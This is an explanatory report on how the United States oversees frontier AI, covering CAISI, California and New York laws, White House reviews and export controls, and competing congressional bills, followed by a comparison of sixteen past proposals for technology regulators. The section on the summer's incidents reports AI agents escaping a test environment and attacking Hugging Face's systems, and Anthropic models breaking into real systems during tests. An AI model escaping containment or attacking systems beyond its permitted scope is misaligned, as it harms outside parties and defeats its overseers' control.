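The United States, like Britain, has an expert AI institute that the executive created without legislation. The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and it is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests advanced models but does not regulate anyone. Members of Congress have proposed many ways of overseeing frontier AI, but none has become law. California and New York now do some of this oversight, and since June 2026 the White House has been intervening over individual models. Three bills that members published in November and December would let the Commerce Department block a model.

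### From a robotics commission to licensing

In September 2014 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Calo observed that agencies were struggling separately with robotics, the Federal Aviation Administration with drones and the Food and Drug Administration with surgical robots. The Department of Transportation had to ask NASA's engineers whether software was making Toyota cars accelerate by themselves. Calo's commission would have advised agencies, legislators and courts and paid for research, but it would not have made rules, at least at first. Congress did not take up the idea.

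Proposals became more ambitious after ChatGPT's release. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. IBM's witness opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses. Critics of licensing argued that it would protect companies already in the market. The subcommittee's chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, warned that companies would outmanoeuvre an agency that lacked money and scientists. That September, he and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent body that would license developers.

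Later bills would have placed AI oversight inside existing departments. A bipartisan Senate bill of December 2024 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing, according to congressional records. Hawley and Blumenthal themselves turned to the Department of Energy in 2025. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the department would test advanced systems, and developers could not sell a system until it met the safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Neither bill has become law.

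### What California and New York enacted

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener that originally would have created a dedicated regulator, the Frontier Model Division, within the state's technology department. Developers of the most expensive models would have certified their compliance to it each year. In August an Assembly committee removed the division after companies objected to the bill, and gave a smaller role to a board inside an existing agency. The legislature passed that version, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

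Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and outside assessment of companies' claims. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted most of this but did not require outside audits, and Newsom signed it that September. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace most of it with rules close to California's.

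| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | The state Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

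Both states also require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. Each state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks the rules. Neither state can test a model or stop its release. New York created an office to oversee frontier developers, but put it inside a department that already regulates banks and insurers.

### The White House against a new regulator

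President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI, while the Senate Commerce Committee worked on a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The committee put the moratorium in a budget bill that was very likely to pass and, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes, required states to comply with it if they wanted federal broadband money. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to attach something similar to the annual defence bill also failed.

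Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on AI on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) places the order at the centre of that month's technology policy. A president cannot override state laws by executive order, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws. It also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI.

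This policy was coherent, but it left the federal government with no legal tool designed for a dangerous model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. For months before that, White House officials had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI and mainly tried to override state safety laws. According to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, their attitude changed markedly after the announcement.

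### Executive Order 14409 and the export controls

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models before release. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government op-ed by two members of Congress, describes a 30-day review period for models that developers chose to submit. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out that the order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

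Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Congress wrote the export control laws mainly for goods and technical knowledge with military uses. A company needs a licence to send a controlled item abroad, and giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. A company offering a model over the internet cannot easily tell which users are foreign nationals, so a strict control can come close to a ban on general release.

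On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans questioned the decision, asking the Commerce Department about its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process because they thought the controls could set a significant precedent (Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards and haphazard responses to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

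In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), posted on Sen. Gillibrand's office's website, senators asked who was responsible for judging a model's risk and deciding on its release, export and continued use. They named as possible participants the Commerce Department, CAISI, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the White House science office and the National Security Council. Legislators could hardly hold anyone accountable for these decisions without knowing which of the seven had made them.

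The Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a de facto licensing regime, but that the steps together amount to one. The label goes a little too far, because a licensing law bars a company from starting until a public body approves, while under the June order a company can refuse to submit its model. But a developer that has seen the government put export controls on a competitor's model has a strong reason to seek clearance first. A licensing law would also give companies published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, none of which the American system openly offers.

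By mid-October the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last of these matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had to negotiate with Washington in 2026 to keep its early access to models. The US government can reasonably keep some tests secret, since a detailed test for hacking ability could help attackers, but this does not justify hiding which models are covered or the legal basis for restricting them.

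### The superintelligence task force

The White House has also formed a task force on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across most fields. The task force, called the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

No act of Congress requires companies to hire such auditors, so the deadline's force depends on what companies think the government might do to a developer that ignored it. After June, they have reason to take that seriously. No federal law sets standards for the auditors either, so a company could comply with an audit that was not very demanding. The president can change the task force's instructions or close it without asking Congress.

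In nine months, the administration went from asking Congress not to create a new regulator to reviewing models and setting a deadline for audits, though it still formally opposes licensing. A future president could abandon the system as quickly as this one set it up, and companies cannot be sure that the government will treat them and their competitors alike.

### A statutory footing for CAISI

The most modest proposal would write CAISI into law. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this and rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A later Commerce Secretary could not then abolish it without Congress. The center would still have no power to make companies do anything.

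The committee's disagreement was about money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports these figures:

| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Congress appropriated for fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| The bill would authorise for 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| Obernolte's amendment, which he withdrew | $100 million |

Obernolte said his own bill's figure was too low for the center's responsibilities. He withdrew the amendment after saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more than $20 million but did not want the funding to endanger the bill's progress. Obernolte offered and withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

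An authorization only permits spending, and Congress can appropriate less. Even the full $20 million would give CAISI far less than the £100 million that Britain initially gave its frontier AI taskforce in 2023. A budget that small would make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. The cap on experts may matter as much as the money, because a center that cannot hire enough specialists cannot make good use of a larger budget.

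Even bills that committees approve unanimously may not get a vote in the full House. In 2024, committees in both chambers approved bills to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, but neither bill reached the floor. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026 and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), remains a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department.

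### The first federal drafts of 2026

On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also published a 269-page discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Large developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. Those that failed to comply would have faced civil penalties and court injunctions, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The draft's first title covered both CAISI and the frontier rules, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

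For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The White House had been sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios's *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws.

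Bullock's objection is strong because the state laws already exist, while federal rules would need time to take effect. So far the differences between states are fairly small, which weakens the main argument for preemption, that developers should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 when lives are in danger, would meet the deadlines in both California and New York. The argument for preemption would be stronger if states began to require different tests or set conflicting safety standards, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* mentions further California bills on audits.

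On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the draft's frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to make rules, receive incident reports and license outside auditors, called independent verification organisations in the bill. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this officer, so Senate confirmation would not be needed. The officer would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety plans and for the auditors.

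The July bill would thus have licensed auditors rather than models. Its requirements increased with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, counted development spending however a company recorded it, presumably so that large developers could not use accounting choices to appear small. The bill also kept the idea of uniform national standards. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws the bill would have displaced.

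### The summer's incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) recounts four cases, which Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test environments had been connected to the internet by mistake, and the models had discounted signs that the targets were real.

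The OpenAI incident gave the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act a better argument for the bill but did not inspire it, because they had published most of its content seven weeks earlier. In the release that Trahan's office issued with the bill, cosponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would have required developers to report any loss of control over a model, and any case outside a planned test in which a model deceived its developer to get around safeguards.

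Other members asked for stronger powers. On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a separate House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, sought to add requirements on containing models to it and wanted a committee to take it up in September. His proposal was well targeted because the escape happened during testing, and a rule that applied only at a model's release would have come too late.

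In September the pressure came from several sides at once. IAPP reported that OpenAI had urged congressional offices to pass safety legislation. Ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, called the incidents "warning shots" and asked House leaders to move existing bills (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). On the same day a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate with three minimum demands, in a letter published by ARI (2026), or Americans for Responsible Innovation:

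- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent experts should audit advanced models, and companies should have no choice about it.
- Federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed.

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were considering a different bargain. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. This trade has some merit if the federal power is real and Congress funds it. The coalition feared that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker federal rules.

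Companies also tried to shape the legislation. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it even harder, legally, to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that asks for regulation may want a particular, fairly mild kind.

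### The three bills of November and December

Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act in November without Obernolte as a formal cosponsor, although she has said they are still talking. On 19 November three House members, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Targeted News Service reported that they released the draft text on 2 December and that Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

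The comparison below relies mainly on the analysis by Hashim and colleagues.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage in early December | Revised bill, Democratic sponsor | Discussion draft, sponsors from both parties | Introduced in the Senate, Democratic sponsor |
| Where the regulator sits | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with a large role for CAISI | Commerce Department |
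| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes | Yes, as conditions for approval |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary | No release without prior approval |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

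All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, require some outside testing, and let the government stop a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the drafts of June, July and September. This may be partly because Democrats wrote two of the bills on their own and did not have to trade preemption for Republican support. Republicans are also not united behind preemption. Maloy, a Republican, wanted to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

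The bills differ most in what happens when the regulator does nothing. The MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until the regulator approved it, so a slow or understaffed regulator would hold up every new release. The other two bills would allow a model to go on sale unless officials stepped in, so a slow regulator would let a dangerous one through. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It would at least replace unpublished criteria with a procedure set out in law.

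The sponsors also disagree about who should do the testing. Independent organisations could start sooner and might pay specialists more than the government can. But if developers choose and pay them, the testers will have a commercial reason to be lenient, as financial auditors do, and the regulator would have to supervise them closely. Schiff had argued in September for independent monitors inside the companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Government evaluators would avoid the commercial conflict, but the SAFE AI Act would need many more of them than CAISI can now afford, and the $20 million a year in the CAISI bill is too little to pay for them.

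The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would deal directly with how fast companies develop AI. It would let CAISI require a developer to limit how quickly its models' capabilities grow, or the resources it puts into them, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. This matters because the July escape involved a model under test, and some of the greatest risks may arise inside a company before it sells anything.

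The SAFE AI Act would impose civil fines and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people or companies. After an incident like the one in July, a company whose systems an agent had attacked could seek compensation from the developer without waiting for a regulator to act. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act relied on civil penalties and injunctions. Under every version, a large developer would probably worry more about losing the right to release a model than about a fine.

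Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill but see a serious problem with its timing. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Some delay is unavoidable because officials need time to write standards and recruit evaluators, but if Congress passed the act early in 2027, the full system would not begin until the second half of 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days for its main rules, which would be quicker but leave little time to consult.

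The SAFE AI Act meets all three of the coalition's September demands. The revised FRONTIER Act meets the two on outside assessment and state laws but has no binding federal standards, so companies would still largely decide what counts as safe enough. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would be stricter than anything the coalition asked for.

### How independent the regulator would be

All three bills would place the regulator in a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. The Commerce Department also promotes American industry and exports, so it would have to restrict companies it is supposed to help. The European Commission has a similar conflict. Commerce is a practical choice because it already houses CAISI and runs the export controls, and using it avoids the cost and delay of creating a new agency.

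Some members of Congress want a separate institution. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, has called for an independent agency. In September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and his allies proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The two bodies would differ in their independence from the president. A department would put an AI secretary in the Cabinet, but the president could fire that secretary at will, as with the Commerce Secretary. An independent agency would normally have several members with fixed terms.

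Fixed terms may not be enough to protect an AI regulator's members from dismissal, since they did not protect members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board from Trump in 2025. An AI agency would be under more pressure, because its decisions could cost powerful companies billions of dollars. A multi-member agency is still harder to control than one official in a department, since its decisions need a majority and dismissing members is public. But a hostile president could easily stop it working by leaving it without a quorum. A law could reduce that risk by letting senior staff keep testing models and issuing emergency orders while seats were empty.

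Congress also has to settle who would oversee the regulator. In the House, AI bills fall to several committees. The science committee handled the CAISI bill, while Trahan sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has a claim to jurisdiction over rules for companies. Beyer and the other SAFE AI Act sponsors say they are working with the committees of jurisdiction. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, set out her own six-principle framework for frontier AI in October (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Senators now disagree about whether to create a new committee for AI. A dedicated committee could build expertise and would know which agency heads to question, but existing committees would have to give up some of their power.

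## What separated the adopted proposals from the neglected ones

It is not yet known what Congress will do with the three AI bills of late 2026, but the outcomes of sixteen earlier proposals for technology bodies are known. Governments created three as proposed and six in weaker form, and later closed four of those six. They assigned the work of two others to existing institutions and rejected the remaining five. No single cause separates the successes from the failures. The most useful questions are whether anyone stood to lose something important without the new body, and whether an existing institution could plausibly claim to be doing the job already.

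### Sixteen proposals compared

The table covers proposals from commissions, committees, parliaments and learned academies. "Years to decision" is the time from the report to the act or ministerial announcement that decided whether the proposed body would be created. The table leaves out bodies that no inquiry recommended, such as California's privacy agency. It also leaves out a 2020 New Zealand proposal for an overseer of police DNA work, which ministers have accepted but not scheduled.

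| Proposal | Trigger | Existing body able to do the work | Outside obligation | Industry's position | Sponsor in government | Powers sought | Years to decision | First outcome | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US privacy board or similar entity, 1977 | Computer files on citizens | Budget office, in part | None | Hardly affected | None | Rules for federal agencies; advice | 3 | Refused | None |
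| British Data Protection Authority, 1978 | Computer files on citizens | None | European convention; fear of lost trade | Computer industry wanted a law | Home Office, reluctantly | Binding codes, inspection, prosecution | 6 | Weaker form | Exists, with larger powers |
| British embryo licensing authority, 1984 | First IVF birth | None | None | Researchers wanted it | Health ministers | Licensing | 6 | As proposed | Exists |
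| Canadian reproductive technologies commission, 1993 | Citizens' campaign | None at federal level | None | Unclear | Health ministry, slowly | Licensing | 10 | Weaker form | Closed |
| New Zealand Bioethics Council, 2001 | Dispute over genetic modification | Risk management authority, in part | None | Favourable | Environment minister | Advice | Under 1 | Weaker form | Closed |
| New Zealand biotechnology commissioner, 2001 | Dispute over genetic modification | Science ministry, in cabinet's view | None | Favourable | None | Investigation and audit | Under 1 | Refused | None |
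| Human Genetics Commission of Australia, 2003 | Fear of genetic discrimination | Medical research council | None | Life insurers in favour | Ministers, for a committee only | Advice; vetting of tests | 2 | Weaker form | Closed |
| US civil liberties board, 2004 | 11 September attacks | None | None | No direct stake | Members of Congress | Oversight and advice | Under 1 | As proposed | Exists, without a quorum |
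| New Zealand Communications Tribunal, 2012 | Cyberbullying | District Court | None | Unclear | Minister, but not for the tribunal | Orders to remove material | Under 1 | Given to existing body | Court does the work |
| New Zealand news media authority, 2013 | Growth of online news | Separate complaints bodies | None | Little interest | None | Standards for voluntary members | Under 1 | Refused | None |
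| Irish Digital Safety Commissioner, 2016 | Online abuse | Broadcasting regulator, in part | EU directive, from 2018 | Unclear | Communications minister | Directions to remove material, with court backing | 6 | As proposed | Exists |
| British Commission on AI, 2016 | Advances in AI | None | None | Unclear | None | Advice | Under 1 | Refused | None |
| British data stewardship body, 2017 | Growing use of data | Information Commissioner, in part | None | Unclear | Digital ministers | Monitoring and standards | Under 1 | Weaker form | Closed |
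| EU robotics and AI agency, 2017 | Advances in robotics | European Commission | None | Unclear | None at first | Expert advice | 7 | Given to existing body | Commission enforces AI rules |
| British Digital Authority, 2019 | Overlapping regulators | The regulators jointly | None | Unclear | None | Instructions to regulators | No clear decision | Refused | Voluntary forum |
| Australian AI Safety Commissioner, 2021 | Growing use of AI | Sector regulators, in part | Summit pledge, 2024 | Unclear | Industry ministers, from 2025 | Advice and investigation | 4 | Weaker form | Institute inside a department |

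Sixteen cases are enough to rule out simple explanations but too few to measure how much any cause matters. The sample is also not random, because it includes only proposals that attracted enough attention for somebody to document them. Companies' views are unclear in half the cases. Most of the evidence on motives comes from what ministers chose to say in public, though the White House papers on the 1974 Privacy Act are a rare exception.

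Causes also tend to occur together. Britain's embryo authority had a profession that wanted it, a health department prepared to legislate and no rival institution, so nobody can tell which of these it needed. Some entries also depend on hindsight, because an existing agency looks capable partly because a government later gave it the work. In 1974, a Senate committee thought the White House budget office was a poor choice to supervise privacy, but Congress chose it.

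### Crises

The best evidence that a crisis helps recommendations get adopted is about American security policy. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, the political scientist Jordan Tama studied all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He separated commissions that followed a disaster or a government scandal from those the president or Congress set up in calmer times to promote a policy. Tama expected the crisis commissions to have more influence, because a crisis makes existing arrangements unpopular and a unanimous report by respected people from both parties gives politicians a plan to rally around.

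Tama measured influence in two ways, according to a set of reviews of his book (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*). He checked whether the government had wholly or partly adopted a commission's main recommendations within two years. He also interviewed 209 people, mostly commissioners, their staff and officials, and asked them to rate the commissions' impact from one to five. The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

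Tama (2011) reports in *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War* that statistical tests supported his expectation about crises. Commissions also did better if the executive branch had created them or if their mandate was fairly narrow. The 9/11 Commission is an exception to both patterns, because Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate.

Other counts of American commissions differ, partly because they measure different things. Tama cites Thomas Wolanin, who studied 99 commissions and found that the government had acted on an important recommendation from about half of them. He also cites Amy Zegart, who found that the government ignored the vast majority of proposals from intelligence commissions in the decade before September 2001. A commission that had one important proposal adopted out of fifty would count as a success by Wolanin's method but would add 49 failures to Zegart's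 count. Her finding also fits Tama's theory, because most of the commissions of the 1990s did not follow a crisis.

A crisis can also revive a neglected proposal. In January 2001 a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of an attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. The press and the new administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman invited both men to testify and introduced a bill based on their plan, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, as Tama (2011) recounts in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*.

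Among the sixteen proposals, only the American civil liberties board clearly followed a disaster, and Congress created it within five months. But Britain's embryo authority and Ireland's online safety commissioner were created without one. In 1974, legislators reduced the proposed privacy regulator to a temporary study commission even though President Nixon had just resigned over Watergate.

Tama's two-year limit also gives odd results for oversight bodies. Only four of the sixteen proposals would pass it: the American board, New Zealand's Bioethics Council, Britain's data ethics centre and, barely, Australia's genetics committee. Governments have since closed three of the four, and the American board has lost its quorum. Britain's embryo and data protection regulators and Ireland's commissioner, which all have substantial legal powers today, took about six years and would count as failures.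 Two years was reasonable for Tama's commissions, since many of their recommendations needed only a presidential order, but it is too short for a regulator that needs its own act of Parliament.

Crises have more reliably strengthened existing bodies than created new ones. Britain's data protection regulator gained the power to fine after the tax authority lost data, and Australia's online safety commissioner gained new powers after the Christchurch attacks. In both cases a minister could respond within months by amending an act, without having to find staff, premises and a chair.

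The cases are more consistent with Tama's finding on who sets up the inquiry. Five of the sixteen proposals came from a legislature, one of its committees or a commission it had created, and only one of those five, the proposal for the American civil liberties board, led to a new body. Eight of the other eleven did. Tama's explanation is that Congress takes longer to appoint a commission, so the opportunity may pass. In Britain, a more likely reason is that parliamentary committees choose their own subjects, so a minister may receive a report that nobody in government wanted.

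### Existing institutions and outside obligations

Governments created a new body in four of the five cases where no existing institution could do the work, and in five of the eleven where one could do at least part of it. Of those five, only Ireland's turned out as proposed. This is one of the clearer patterns in the table, even allowing for hindsight. Finance ministries dislike paying for a new body when an old one might do, and recommending bodies often prefer to use existing institutions too, as Australia's law reform commission does.

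Whether an existing institution already did the job does not fully explain which proposals were adopted. No British institution had the job of the proposed Commission on AI in 2016, yet ministers refused the proposal within months. A government can easily leave a job undone if nobody has ever done it. Ireland already had a broadcasting regulator and could have added online safety to its duties, but it created one larger regulator for both, which avoided having two overlapping institutions.

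Ireland also had a legal duty to regulate video platforms for the whole EU. Britain in the early 1980s faced a less formal pressure, the risk that other European countries would stop sending it personal data. These were the two strongest outside obligations in the table, and both countries legislated, though each took six years. The obligations worked mainly by keeping the subject on ministers' agendas. Ireland's plan survived an election and a missed deadline, which could easily have ended a purely domestic proposal.

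Governments that make international commitments usually do only what those commitments specify. Britain's first data protection law did little more than the European convention required, and Australia's ministers met a vague summit pledge by creating an AI institute with no legal powers. Such a commitment isn't necessary, since Parliament created Britain's embryo authority to license fertility clinics without any treaty requiring it.

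### Industry support and the size of the request

Embryo researchers are the best example of a profession that wanted regulation, because they feared their work would be banned without the embryo authority. Industry approval alone did much less to get proposals adopted. Australia's life insurers supported the Human Genetics Commission, and supporters of genetic modification saw merit in New Zealand's biotechnology commissioner. Ministers weakened the Australian proposal and refused the New Zealand one, and neither industry had much reason to complain. Insurers, for example, could keep using genetic results without the commission.

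Removing opposition did not help much either. Congress did not create the American privacy entity proposed in 1977, even though it posed little threat to companies. In California in 2024, companies' objections helped remove the proposed Frontier Model Division from a bill. Industry opposition seems to do more to stop a new body than industry approval does to get one created.

The table gives little support for the idea that governments accept small requests and refuse large ones. Both proposals for licensing, which were among the most demanding, became acts of Parliament. Five proposals were mainly for expert advice: New Zealand's Bioethics Council, Australia's genetics and AI commissioners, Britain's AI commission and the EU's robotics agency. None has led to an independent body that exists today.

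A modest proposal, such as one for an advisory body, is easy to accept but also easy to replace. Ministers can give the work to a committee or a team in a department and say, fairly truthfully, that they have met the need. They can also set up an adviser without legislation and later close it the same way. Licensing needs an act, and once clinics depend on a licence, the government must find someone else to issue it before closing the licensing body. Inquiries probably recommend licensing only where the case for action is already strong, which may explain part of the pattern.

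The four bodies that governments closed had either no powers over anyone outside government or powers they never used. The main exception to the lack of powers was Canada's fertility agency, which had a licensing act but closed without issuing a licence. Britain's Data Protection Registrar was much weaker than the authority Lindop's committee had wanted, but it served enforcement notices, had a continuing legal role, and outlasted the government that had insisted on keeping it small.

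### Ministers, elections and time in Parliament

Studies of British reviews emphasize individual ministers more than crises. Paxton and Rutter's *Reviewing reviews* (2025), an Institute for Government report, examined 66 independent reviews that British ministers commissioned between 2010 and 2024, but did not calculate how many the government implemented. Drawing on well-known cases and interviews with reviewers, it attributes failures to cost, weak political support and the departure of the minister who asked for the review. For example, Michael Gove commissioned a national food strategy in 2018, but a successor received it three years later and largely rejected it.

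Paxton and Rutter also compare two reviews of expensive social policies. The Pensions Commission of the mid-2000s spread the costs by pairing a new employer contribution with a higher state pension age, and the government adopted its main proposal. The Dilnot review of 2011 proposed a cap on what people pay for social care without saying how to fund it. Successive governments put off the cap even after Parliament had legislated for it. Funding matters for regulators too. Britain's embryo authority is funded mainly by clinics' fees, while New Zealand's Bioethics Council depended on one ministry's budget.

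The Law Commission of England and Wales has a longer record. Jolley (2019), in *Independence and Implementation*, gives adoption rates that Shona Wilson Stark calculated for each decade's reports:

| Reports published | Implemented, at least in part |
|---|---|
| 1965–1974 | 96% |
| 1975–1984 | 85% |
| 1985–1994 | 83% |
| 1995–2004 | 72% |
| 2005–2014 | 50% |

The last figure exaggerates the decline because governments have had less time to act on recent reports. Jolley, who worked at the commission, still accepts that the rate has fallen. He cites Sir Terence Etherton, who chaired the commission from 2006 to 2009 and blamed a busier legislative programme and rapid changes of minister. In Etherton's first 15 months, four junior ministers were responsible for the commission.

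Since 2010 the commission has been able to start a project only if the relevant minister declares a serious intention to reform that area of law. It also relies more on departments for money, because its core grant fell from about £4 million in 2010 to a forecast £1.9 million for 2019–20, and payments for particular projects made up most of the difference. These changes should raise the adoption rate, but partly by keeping the commission away from subjects that no minister wants to reform.

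Teasdale's *Implementation of Law Reform Proposals in the United Kingdom* (2021) examines why governments had not implemented about a third of the Law Commission's 231 reports by March 2019. Some reports were too politically uncomfortable, and others were too technical to interest ministers. Some waited so long that new laws or court rulings made them out of date. Ministers often said that Parliament lacked time, but Teasdale is sceptical, citing research from the 1990s showing that Law Commission bills take up very little time in either chamber. A claimed lack of time often means that no minister was prepared to give the bill priority.

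A sponsor may want new rules but not the new body proposed alongside them. A New Zealand minister asked the Law Commission to speed up its work on cyberbullying and accepted most of its plan, but gave the proposed tribunal's work to the District Court. Britain's Home Office sponsored data protection legislation but resisted independent supervision of the police, for whom it was responsible.

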